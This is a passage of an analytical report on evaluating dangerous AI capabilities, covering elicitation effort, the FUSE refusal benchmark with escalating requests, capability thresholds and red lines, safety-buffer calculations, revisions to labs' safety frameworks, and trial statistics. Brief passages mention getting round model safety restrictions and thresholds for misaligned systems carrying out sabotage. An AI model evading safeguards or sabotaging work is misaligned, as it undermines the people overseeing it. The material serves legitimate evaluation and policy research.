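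Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to publish three scores together: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Suppose these were 20, 70 and 35 per cent. The model helps people, but with it they score only half as high as it does alone, perhaps because they ask poor questions or ignore good answers. Practice or a better interface might close much of that gap without any change to the model. If the evaluator published only the first and third scores, readers would not know about the gap.

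The effect can also be zero or negative, for instance if a confident wrong answer misleads people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### How much elicitation is enough?

The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching elicitation to what the actor in the threat model would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. For an unsophisticated attacker, evaluators might try ordinary prompts and freely available tools. For a sophisticated one, they might also train the model further and build software around it.

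Zhang wants evaluators to write this match down before testing. They could take the amount of money from records of past attacks. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all fell in Zhang's two lowest spending bands, below $50,000 in today's money. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its chemical weapons programme. An elicitation budget suited to most of the European plots could be far too small for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, and the size of the budget affects results. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models succeed at more cyber tasks when evaluators let them generate more text, and earlier evaluations that allowed little text probably underestimated what attackers could do.

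The number of attempts should also match what the actor could make. A model that solves a task in 5 per cent of independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in a hundred. But the insider from the earlier example may set off an alarm with the first failure, so a score based on a hundred attempts doesn't suit that case.

Under Microsoft's safety framework, elicitation should reflect the resources of the actors in each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives this part of the framework a score of 75 per cent. Its reviewers approve of the principle but want to know what resources Microsoft assumes those actors have, and how much computing power it would use for further training. Without this information, outsiders can't judge whether the effort was sufficient.

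When a model fails, the evaluator should find out why. The Forum sorts the causes into easily fixed problems, such as a poor prompt or a broken tool; obstacles that certain attackers could sometimes overcome; and real limits of the model. Only the last kind gives much support to an inability argument.

A model that refuses a task can also score as if it were unable to do it. Developers therefore keep versions of their models with reduced safety restrictions, for assessment only, and sometimes give them extra training in the ability under test. The Forum's reason is that motivated people may find ways around the restrictions on the public version. These versions are suitable for testing what a model can do, but testing how well its safeguards work requires leaving them on. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which safeguards were active, because a developer that publishes only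 results obtained with safeguards on can make its model seem less dangerous than it is.

Tools also improve after release. A model might fail a bottleneck assessment with current tools and pass it a few months later with better software around it. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for this, or treating the result as valid for a limited time and setting a date for the next test. An expiry date doesn't help much if the model's weights are published, because the developer can't recall the model if the second result is worse. The first test then has to allow for improvements over a much longer period, and I doubt anyone can estimate those well.

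### Which kind of evidence?

The same assumption can lead to anything from a quiz to a laboratory trial.

| Evidence | Cost | Speed | Closeness to the claim that novices can learn laboratory skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Low once written | Fast, mostly automatic | Distant: measures what the model can answer |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time | Slower | Closer: experts judge whether the advice would help |
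| Computer-based human studies | Participants' time and supervision | Slower | Closer: novices use the model, but do no physical work |
| Physical trials | $1.9 million for the Active Site trial | Months | Closest: novices do the work |

Question sets have become less useful as models improve. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. A harder group of tasks still separates models, and recent gains have been concentrated in that group.

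Red-teamers can follow up on a vague answer and notice when good advice is mixed with bad. But the result depends heavily on which experts take part and what they are given, and Zhang argues it also depends on which attacker they have in mind. For example, if ten virologists judge whether a model would help them, they haven't tested whether it would help a novice.

In computer-based studies, the intended users work with the model themselves. In the study where novices became about four times as accurate, participants could use several leading models of 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Such a study is still a substitute for testing the laboratory claim directly, but it may be as close as a test can get for a claim about planning or researching a target, because an attacker would also do that work at a computer.

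SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls uplift studies on biological tasks the strongest evidence of AI-enabled biological risk, but argues that cheaper evaluations, which rank lower, are still useful. That seems right as long as the cheaper evaluations serve a different purpose. They can be run on every release to show which models warrant an uplift study.

### FUSE and the separation of scores

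*FUSE* (September 2026) tries to keep several of these measurements separate. It tests twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology and gives each a profile with separate entries. *Knowledge* comes from multiple-choice questions, weighted by difficulty. *Defence* measures how well the service resists five rounds of increasingly insistent requests. *Harm* measures how usable the model's answers are when it complies, and the researchers report it next to the share of requests that produced no such answer.

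Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but their defence scores were 89.9 and 60.2 out of 100, a difference that a single combined number would have hidden. The researchers illustrate the problem by multiplying compliance rate by severity. GPT-3.5 answered every harm query, with an average severity of 69.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 89.5 per cent, with an average severity of 77.1. The products are nearly equal, at 69.6 and 69.0, even though GPT-3.5 complied more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more severe answers.

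Even the separate entries may combine the model's behaviour with that of filters outside it. Claude Opus 4 returned an empty reply in 68 per cent of turns in the defence test, probably because an external filter removed the text, and *FUSE* counts an empty reply as a successful refusal. In the scenarios without empty replies, the model's defence score was 69.4. The overall score, which includes the empty replies, might help someone decide whether to trust the service, but not whether the weights could safely be published.

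The harm score is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 got only 44 per cent of the chemistry questions right, yet its severity score was within nine points of the highest in the group. The scoring guide covers completeness, ease of implementation, access to resources and novelty, but has no separate item for correctness. An AI model scored the answers, and it rated a sample of fifty 18.4 points higher than three human experts did. The researchers therefore use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

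*FUSE* assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy, no specialist knowledge and no laboratory. The study included no such people and no comparison group with a search engine. The novelty item is meant to measure what a model adds to public sources, but it records the scoring model's rating of a text. Someone would have to give the text to novices to find out whether it helps them make progress.

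## How are early-warning thresholds and red lines set before testing?

The 10 per cent success rate in the insider example from Gekker and colleagues was only a working assumption. Every evaluation needs such a level, because nobody can use a score to make a decision until someone has decided which scores are too high. Developers try to write these levels down before testing begins. But they use "threshold" for several different things, and a number that is sensible for one can make no sense for another.

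### From a risk to a test score

In the four-step chain used earlier, the developer's limit of a 3 per cent chance of success corresponded to a value of 0.25 for step 3. If step 3 is laboratory work by novices, the developer could write down the following levels, all of them invented:

| Term | What it describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | An attempt succeeds 3 per cent of the time |
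| Capability threshold | What people can do with the system, or what it can do alone | 25 per cent of novices can do the laboratory work |
| Red line | A capability threshold with a fixed consequence | At 25 per cent, no public release without specified safeguards |
| Early-warning threshold | A lower level that triggers preparation | At 10 per cent, run a larger trial and start building the safeguards |
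| Test score | The result on one proxy task | 14 of 100 participants finished |

The 25 per cent is right only while the other steps stay where they are. If experts learned that step 4 succeeds 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, the same risk threshold would put the capability threshold at 12.5 per cent, and 14 finishers in 100 would be past it. A developer that had recorded the 25 per cent without the reasoning behind it could easily miss this. (Whether 14 in 100 is enough data to place a model on either side of a line is a separate problem.)

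Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of a red line to humanitarian law and arms control, where bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable however carefully they are managed. AI developers mostly use a conditional version, in which a model may cross the line if certain safeguards are in place. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published their own frameworks.

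### Why most schemes limit capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler and colleagues, defines capability thresholds as capabilities, fixed in advance, at which a developer needs additional safety measures. The paper argues that risk stems from what models can do, and that capability is easier to evaluate than risk. For example, an evaluator can count the novices who finish a procedure, but estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people would try, whether they could get the materials and how often the police would catch them.

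Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds can still help a developer decide where to set capability thresholds, as in the calculation above. Gekker and colleagues also prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed one.

The drawback is that the developer may never state how much harm it is prepared to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers publish a maximum, expressed as a probability and a severity. Without one, the paper argues, developers set the acceptable risk implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and outsiders struggle to scrutinise that choice. A published maximum also lets outsiders see when a developer relaxes its standard. Publishing one is compatible with the view of Koessler and colleagues, since a developer can publish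 both the risk it tolerates and the capability level it derived from that risk, then use the capability level for daily decisions.

### Fixing the level before the result

Anyone who chooses a threshold after seeing the result can choose one that the model hasn't reached. Suppose 30 of 100 novices in a trial succeed with the model. Before the trial, reasonable people might have set the threshold at 25 or at 40. Afterwards, a company with a launch date will find the arguments for 40 more persuasive and a critic of the company will prefer 25, though both may be sincere.

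Gekker and colleagues set three requirements for a capability threshold:

1. Evaluators can measure it with reasonable convenience.
2. It corresponds strongly to the threat model, so that someone can justify the claim that reaching it makes the harm more likely.
3. Experts who examine the results can agree on whether the model has passed it.

They call the third requirement crucial, but their own example only partly meets it. Evaluators can run the insider's code a hundred times and count how often it wipes the server. The other condition is that standard security products would miss the code "with high probability", and experts could easily disagree about whether it is met unless they are given a percentage and a list of products.

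The threshold can be, for example, a test score, the number of software weaknesses found from a given list, or a description like "high-school level", provided an expert can tell what the description means. A developer can derive its level from a risk threshold or from a baseline, such as the point where the system surpasses what attackers can already do. The tests should include tasks somewhat easier than those at the threshold, so that evaluators can see when a model is approaching the threshold.

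Before testing, evaluators also have to settle some choices that look like technical details. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to turn many scores into one level. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times, plot the success rate at each difficulty, and read off the difficulty at which the curve falls to a cut-off fixed in advance, such as 10 per cent. For example, a model that succeeded at 98, 80, 40, 6 and 0 per cent of tasks at difficulties 1 to 5 would be at level 3.9 with a cut-off of 10 per cent, but at level 2.8 with a cut-off of 50 per cent. Evaluators who chose the cut-off after testing could therefore move the model by a whole level.

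Irregular separates this measurement from the question of which level is dangerous, which depends on the threat model. Attackers can usually carry out a threat with any of several combinations of capabilities, and a system poses the risk if it meets the minimum requirements for one of them. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A system that can only write deceptive emails to chosen employees is irrelevant to that threat, but the risk is very different if it also has basic skill in exploiting weaknesses and moving through a network. A developer that sets a high red line for each skill separately could therefore miss a system that is moderately good at all of them.

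### How large should the safety buffer be?

If evaluators test only for the red line, a model may cross it between two tests, before the developer has built safeguards. The early-warning threshold has to be low enough to allow for both the time between tests and the time needed to build safeguards.

Suppose capability doubles every four months, tests are six months apart, and safeguards take two months to build. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level, so nobody acts. Capability then grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, before the next test shows that the model has passed the warning level. It grows by another factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, while engineers build the safeguards. By the time the safeguards are ready, capability has grown fourfold (2^(8/4) = 4) since the first test.

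The first score may also have been too low, because someone may find better prompts or tools. With a 1.5-fold allowance for better elicitation, the buffer is 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the warning belongs at one sixth of the red line. In general:

buffer = e × 2^((T + S) / D)

where D is the doubling time, T the time between tests, S the time needed for safeguards and e the allowance for elicitation.

Suppose the red line is the ability to complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The warning level is then 6 hours 40 minutes. A model that scores just below the warning level could already complete 10-hour tasks with better elicitation. Its successors would complete tasks of about 28 hours by the next test and 40 hours by the time the safeguards were ready.

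The warning level is very sensitive to the doubling time. In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of task models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, task length grows 6.7-fold in eight months, so the buffer is tenfold and the warning level should be 4 hours.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Growth before safeguards are ready | Buffer with 1.5-fold allowance |
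|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 2 months | 2.2-fold | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 4-fold | 6 |
| 89 days | 6 months | 2 months | 6.7-fold | 10 |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | 2.4-fold | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 8-fold | 12 |

A large buffer creates extra work because many harmless models will set off the warning and then need deeper testing. A developer can't control how fast the field moves, but it can shrink the buffer by testing more often or by building the safeguards before it needs them. If the safeguards already exist, the sixfold buffer falls to about 4.2-fold.

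The calculation assumes that capability grows smoothly at a known rate and is measured on a scale where "twice as capable" is meaningful. Task length is roughly such a scale, but a success rate is not, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent and tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In the laboratory example, one sixth of the 25 per cent red line is about 4 per cent, so if 5 per cent of novices succeed with only the internet, the warning would be triggered without any help from a chatbot. For such measures, evaluators need a different basis for the warning, such as an easier procedure that people would probably master first.

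Anthropic also used to have a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training rather than in capability. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer. Its staff couldn't confidently predict the right buffer with the techniques they had, so they relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It then dropped the sixfold figure from the policy.

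The same revision lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, for the good reason that rushed tests had led to poor elicitation. But with a four-month doubling time, the longer interval raises the necessary buffer from 3.6 to 6, so a developer that lengthens its interval should lower its warning level at the same time.

### Anthropic's move from numbers to arguments

Anthropic's policy is useful to follow because the company publishes a log of its changes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy's first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

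In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using evaluations specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the actual level of concern warrants, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic had already replaced the placeholder tasks named in its first policy with autonomy tests it considered stronger, although under one reading of the rules it should have amended the policy first.

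The October 2024 version also turned one red line into an early-warning threshold. Originally, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic decided that the level of this ability it had first considered did not require those safeguards. A model that reached that level would now prompt more testing and faster preparation.

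The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a safety buffer the policy did not quantify. The company could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold once the required safeguards and a follow-up assessment were complete.

Version 3.4, in effect from July 2026, describes four thresholds and doesn't name a test score for any of them. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed. The thresholds differ a good deal in how precise they are:

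- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The system can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** A well-resourced team could use the system in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes explain that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that the comparison is with the best AI models of 2023.
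- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the system, and it has enough access and ability that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.
- **Automated research.** The system could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

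The second has the kind of actor profile Zhang asks for, and its fixed baseline prevents many small improvements from going unnoticed. The first leaves its most important word, "significantly", to judgement. If a trial found that novices' success rose from 5 to 15 per cent, careful readers could disagree about whether the model had crossed the line.

The fourth threshold has also been hard to apply, even though it is defined numerically. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9 (three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient), the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 because readers could take the original to mean that researchers' productivity had doubled. It revised the wording again in July to address a case in which AI speeds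 up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

An earlier threshold on AI research had already become hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That was a sensible response to an unclear result, since it didn't depend on deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

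Anthropic has also loosened its commitments about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that if one careful company paused, the least careful could set the pace. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed when it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures. In other situations, it can still pause but has not committed to doing so.

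Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists thresholds for automated research and novel weapons that have been updated since the previous report. Anthropic publicly explained each change, and its reasons are plausible. But when a company revises thresholds that its models are approaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definitions are better or just more convenient. It would help them judge if Anthropic also published how its existing models fared under both the old and new wording. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written item on a Swedish news site, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its safety framework, a claim that needs firmer confirmation.

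### Other schemes

Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) summarizes the general idea. A tripwire is a capability that triggers a commitment. If a model has that capability, the developer must either have certain safeguards in place or delay. Much of the later discussion uses this if-then form, although Anthropic's first policy came out more than a year earlier.

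The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented new routes, and it requires safeguards during development as well. The levels are descriptions, and deciding whether a model has reached one takes judgement about many tests. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Even Critical is a conditional red line, since OpenAI still released the model, with access to its strongest cyber capabilities restricted.

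Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the buffer calculation. Under the framework's 2025 versions, the company described "critical capability levels" in words and attached alert thresholds to particular early-warning tests. An alert means a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

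Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both, which is a stricter response than OpenAI attaches to its Critical level.

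In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers looked for paired thresholds, in which a measurable sign of danger triggers a measurable standard for the safeguards, with a safety margin and a commitment to pause if the developer can't meet the standard. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 39 per cent.

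The reviewers scored companies' written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. They acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their finding on vague wording is consistent with Anthropic's decision to stop naming tests in advance, though Anthropic presents the lack of detail as flexibility and the reviewers count it as a weakness.

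The law may give developers another reason to keep thresholds vague. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and the reviewers note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that publishes a numerical threshold gives a regulator something definite to enforce, so it risks more than a company that writes "severe", unless the regulator also sets a minimum standard for what a framework must contain.

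### Will the warning come in time?

An early-warning threshold works only if a weaker ability appears before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates this into two assumptions. The first is that the weaker ability is a necessary precursor, meaning a model can't acquire the dangerous one without it. That is believable in some cases, since a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers have no good general method for showing that one capability must come before another.

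The second assumption is that the gap is wide enough. A precursor and the dangerous capability could arrive together because both depend on a third factor, or a model could go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale. With the sixfold buffer from the earlier calculation, a twelvefold jump between two tests would take a model from half the warning level to the red line. If the whole jump happens within one training run, more frequent testing helps only if evaluators test during the run.

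Barnett and Thiergart think present methods cannot robustly justify the size of the gap. Forecasters might earn some trust through a good record, but they had no such record at the time, and there may not be many generations of models left in which to build one. The paper also lists assumptions about threat models and proxy tasks, which concern the reach of evaluations in general. Barnett and Thiergart say developers should publish and justify each assumption, outside experts should review the justifications, and development should stop if a justification is inadequate.

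Developers could at least check the assumption against their own past models. If the milder ability appeared well before the stronger one in five successive models, that would be some evidence that it will in the sixth, but much weaker evidence if the sixth is trained with a new method. A developer without this evidence shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. It can still treat a warning as a reason to act, because evidence of the milder ability is informative even if the order in which the abilities appear is uncertain.

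### Do concrete red lines lose touch with the risk?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, were about AI systems that automate AI research. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

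One problem with specifying red lines, a forecasting researcher argued, is that the more concrete they are, the more "decoupled" they become from the abstract risk that people worry about. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example. The fear is that AI progress will run away from human control. The threshold uses "double the rate of progress" as a measurable stand-in, and each clarification has had to deal with another case in which the stand-in and the fear don't match. A score on a coding test would be even easier to measure but less closely related to the fear.

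A numerical threshold loses less relevance when the danger itself consists of a definite step. For example, a test of whether novices can complete a laboratory procedure measures something close to what the biological threat model is about. The interviews can't show how researchers in general regard red lines for biology or cyberattacks, because they covered only automated research and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

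Participants also worried that a red line drawn too early could block useful work and that one drawn too late would be useless. One researcher at an AI company expected any fixed threshold to look silly in hindsight, because models might reach it without much happening. Anthropic's reversal on self-copying models gives this view some support. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is fair, because a crude rule will sometimes be wrong but is harder for a company to argue its way around.

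Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting on how far a company has automated its own research. Field and colleagues present these as an alternative to red lines, but a developer could use both at different levels. Crossing the early-warning threshold could trigger a public report and further tests, which would do relatively little harm if the alarm were false. The red line could keep its stricter consequence and its description in words, while a separate, dated document lists the tests and scores currently used to judge whether a model has crossed it. The developer could replace those tests with better ones, but only before seeing how the next model performed on them.

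## How much data does a verdict need?

In the threshold example from the previous section, 14 of 100 novices finished the laboratory task with a chatbot's help. This rate is above the early-warning threshold of 10 per cent and below the red line of 25 per cent, but another 100 novices would probably give a different rate. A *95 per cent confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many trials, 95 per cent of such ranges would contain the true rate. For 14 in 100, the interval runs from about 8 to 22 per cent. The evaluators can be fairly confident that the true rate is below the red line, but they can't tell whether it is above the early-warning threshold.

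If 140 of 1,000 novices finished, the interval would run from 12 to 16 per cent, which would settle the question. But ten times as many participants make the interval only about three times narrower.

### False alarms and missed dangers

When evaluators compare people who have the model with people who don't, they can raise a *false alarm* by concluding that the model helps when the difference was luck, or *miss a danger* by failing to notice that the model helps.

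The usual significance test limits false alarms. Evaluators calculate a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the model had no effect. If the p-value is below 5 per cent, they call the difference *statistically significant*. A model with no effect will therefore cause a false alarm about one time in twenty, whether the trial is large or small.

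The chance of missing a danger depends heavily on the size of the trial. *Power* is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. The table shows roughly how many people each group needs if 5 per cent of novices succeed with only the internet and the test looks only for improvement.

| True success rate with the model | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
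|---|---|---|
| 10% (early-warning threshold) | 340 | 600 |
| 15% | 110 | 190 |
| 25% (red line) | 40 | 70 |

A trial with about 140 people could reliably detect a model at the red line. Detecting one at the early-warning threshold would take about 1,200 people, even though the warning is supposed to come first. This is another reason to base early warnings on an easier task, or on cheap automated tests.

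Many researchers settle for 80 per cent power, which means missing one real effect in five. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95 per cent power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. That example seems too lenient, because a fivefold uplift from a baseline of 5 per cent already reaches the red line, and a trial just large enough to detect it would miss a tripling about four times in ten. The Frontier Model Forum applies the same reasoning to cheap benchmark comparisons, where developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment rather than too few.

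Evaluators who can't add more participants can accept more false alarms instead. With 50 people per group and a true rise from 5 to 15 per cent, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level detects the rise only about half the time. At a 20 per cent level, the test detects it about 80 per cent of the time, but one in five harmless models also triggers an alarm. That false-alarm rate is reasonable if an alarm leads to a larger trial, but probably too high if it stops a release for good.

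### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If one treatment had been better by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, a trial of that size would have had only a 5 per cent chance of a significant result. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

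The same mistake can delay a useful discovery. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks showed a significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 per cent. Altman and Bland blame the long delay in recognising this on the many small trials that had seemed to show no benefit.

In medicine, the convention tends to be cautious, since doctors usually don't adopt a new treatment without positive evidence that it works. But in a dangerous-capability trial, a failure to find an effect counts in favour of releasing the model. Altman and Bland make a similar point about public health, questioning whether an absence of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing.

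A rule that permits release unless the difference is significant also rewards bad trials. Suppose three of five novices succeed with the chatbot and none of five succeed without it. The p-value is about 0.08, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference.

### Fixing the smallest uplift that matters

No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but researchers can show that it is too small to matter. The method is called *equivalence testing*, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, wrote a practical guide to it for psychologists. Adapted to an evaluation, it works like this:

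1. Before the trial, the evaluators fix the smallest uplift that would matter.
2. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval for the uplift.
3. If the whole interval lies below the limit, they call the tested assumption refuted.
4. If the whole interval lies above the limit, they call it supported.
5. If the interval includes the limit, they call the question unresolved.

The standard equivalence test has a limit on each side of zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that researchers run two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and claim equivalence only if both succeed. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. An evaluator worried about misuse needs only the upper limit, because a chatbot that makes novices worse at the task isn't a danger.

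Suppose the smallest uplift that matters is 10 percentage points. These are four invented trials:

| People per group | Success without the model | Success with the model | 90% interval for the uplift, in points | Statistically significant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10% | −3 to 13 | No | Unresolved |
| 600 | 5% | 10% | 2.5 to 7.5 | Yes | Refuted |
| 100 | 5% | 20% | 7.5 to 22.5 | Yes | Unresolved |
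| 100 | 5% | 30% | 17 to 33 | Yes | Supported |

The trials with 60 and 600 people per group found the same success rates. A developer who relied on statistical significance would be reassured by the small trial and alarmed by the large one. The interval rule prevents developers from passing by keeping the trial small. Only the large trial is reassuring under this rule, because it shows that the uplift is real but below the limit.

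The evaluators still need to decide beforehand what happens if the result is unresolved. They could recruit more participants if the study plan allows it, or the developer could treat the assumption as true until there is better evidence. If an unresolved result permits release, the developer again has a reason to prefer small trials.

A strict limit also requires a larger trial. If 5 per cent of people succeed without the model and the model adds nothing, evaluators need about 100 people per group for a 95 per cent chance of ruling out a 10-point uplift. Ruling out a 5-point uplift takes about 410 per group, because halving the limit quadruples the number of participants needed.

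Some fields have a standard limit. In back-pain research, a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale counts as important, because that is where patients begin to report feeling slightly better. Drug researchers treat two versions of a medicine as equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of their drug levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. AI evaluators have no such convention, so they have to derive the limit from the threat model. With a baseline of 5 per cent, the 25 per cent red line corresponds to an uplift of 20 percentage points, and the 10 per cent early-warning threshold to an uplift of 5. Tomek and colleagues point out that stating and justifying the limit lets people who disagree with it argue about it openly.

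*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports the Los Alamos laboratory pilot, rejects this approach and concludes that seeking statistical power or testing formal hypotheses makes no sense for uplift studies. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single go/no-go answer, so researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. That is good advice for a pilot, where watching someone get stuck may be more useful than a p-value. But companies do make go/no-go decisions when they release models, and some of them cite uplift studies in support. McCaslin and colleagues make the more modest demand that researchers state what their experiment does and doesn't have the power to show, which suits both pilots and studies used to support release decisions.

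### When nobody succeeds

Suppose an AI system attempts a cyber task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which such a run of failures would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, in which the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 attempts with no successes, the true rate could still be about 10 per cent, and bounding it at 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a success. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation safe because none of their patients had suffered a particular complication.

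In the insider example, Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at success in 10 per cent of attempts, so 30 failures would only just rule it out. The threshold must be much lower for an attacker who can try 10,000 targets, because even a success rate of 0.1 per cent would give ten successes. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 failures. Evaluators can often run thousands of automated attempts, but a laboratory study with 3,000 novices is impractical.

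Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can also apply it to subgroups. If none of 300 participants succeeds, the limit is 1 per cent for the whole group. If only 30 of them had studied biology, the limit for those 30 is still 10 per cent. Each limit is a ceiling, so the true rate may be far lower.

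The calculation assumes independent attempts under the conditions that matter. Three hundred attempts at one puzzle give a good bound on the success rate for that puzzle but a poor one for cyberattacks in general. The calculation also accounts only for chance, so if a broken tool caused the failures, 3,000 attempts would be no more informative than 30.

### Many comparisons and prior commitments

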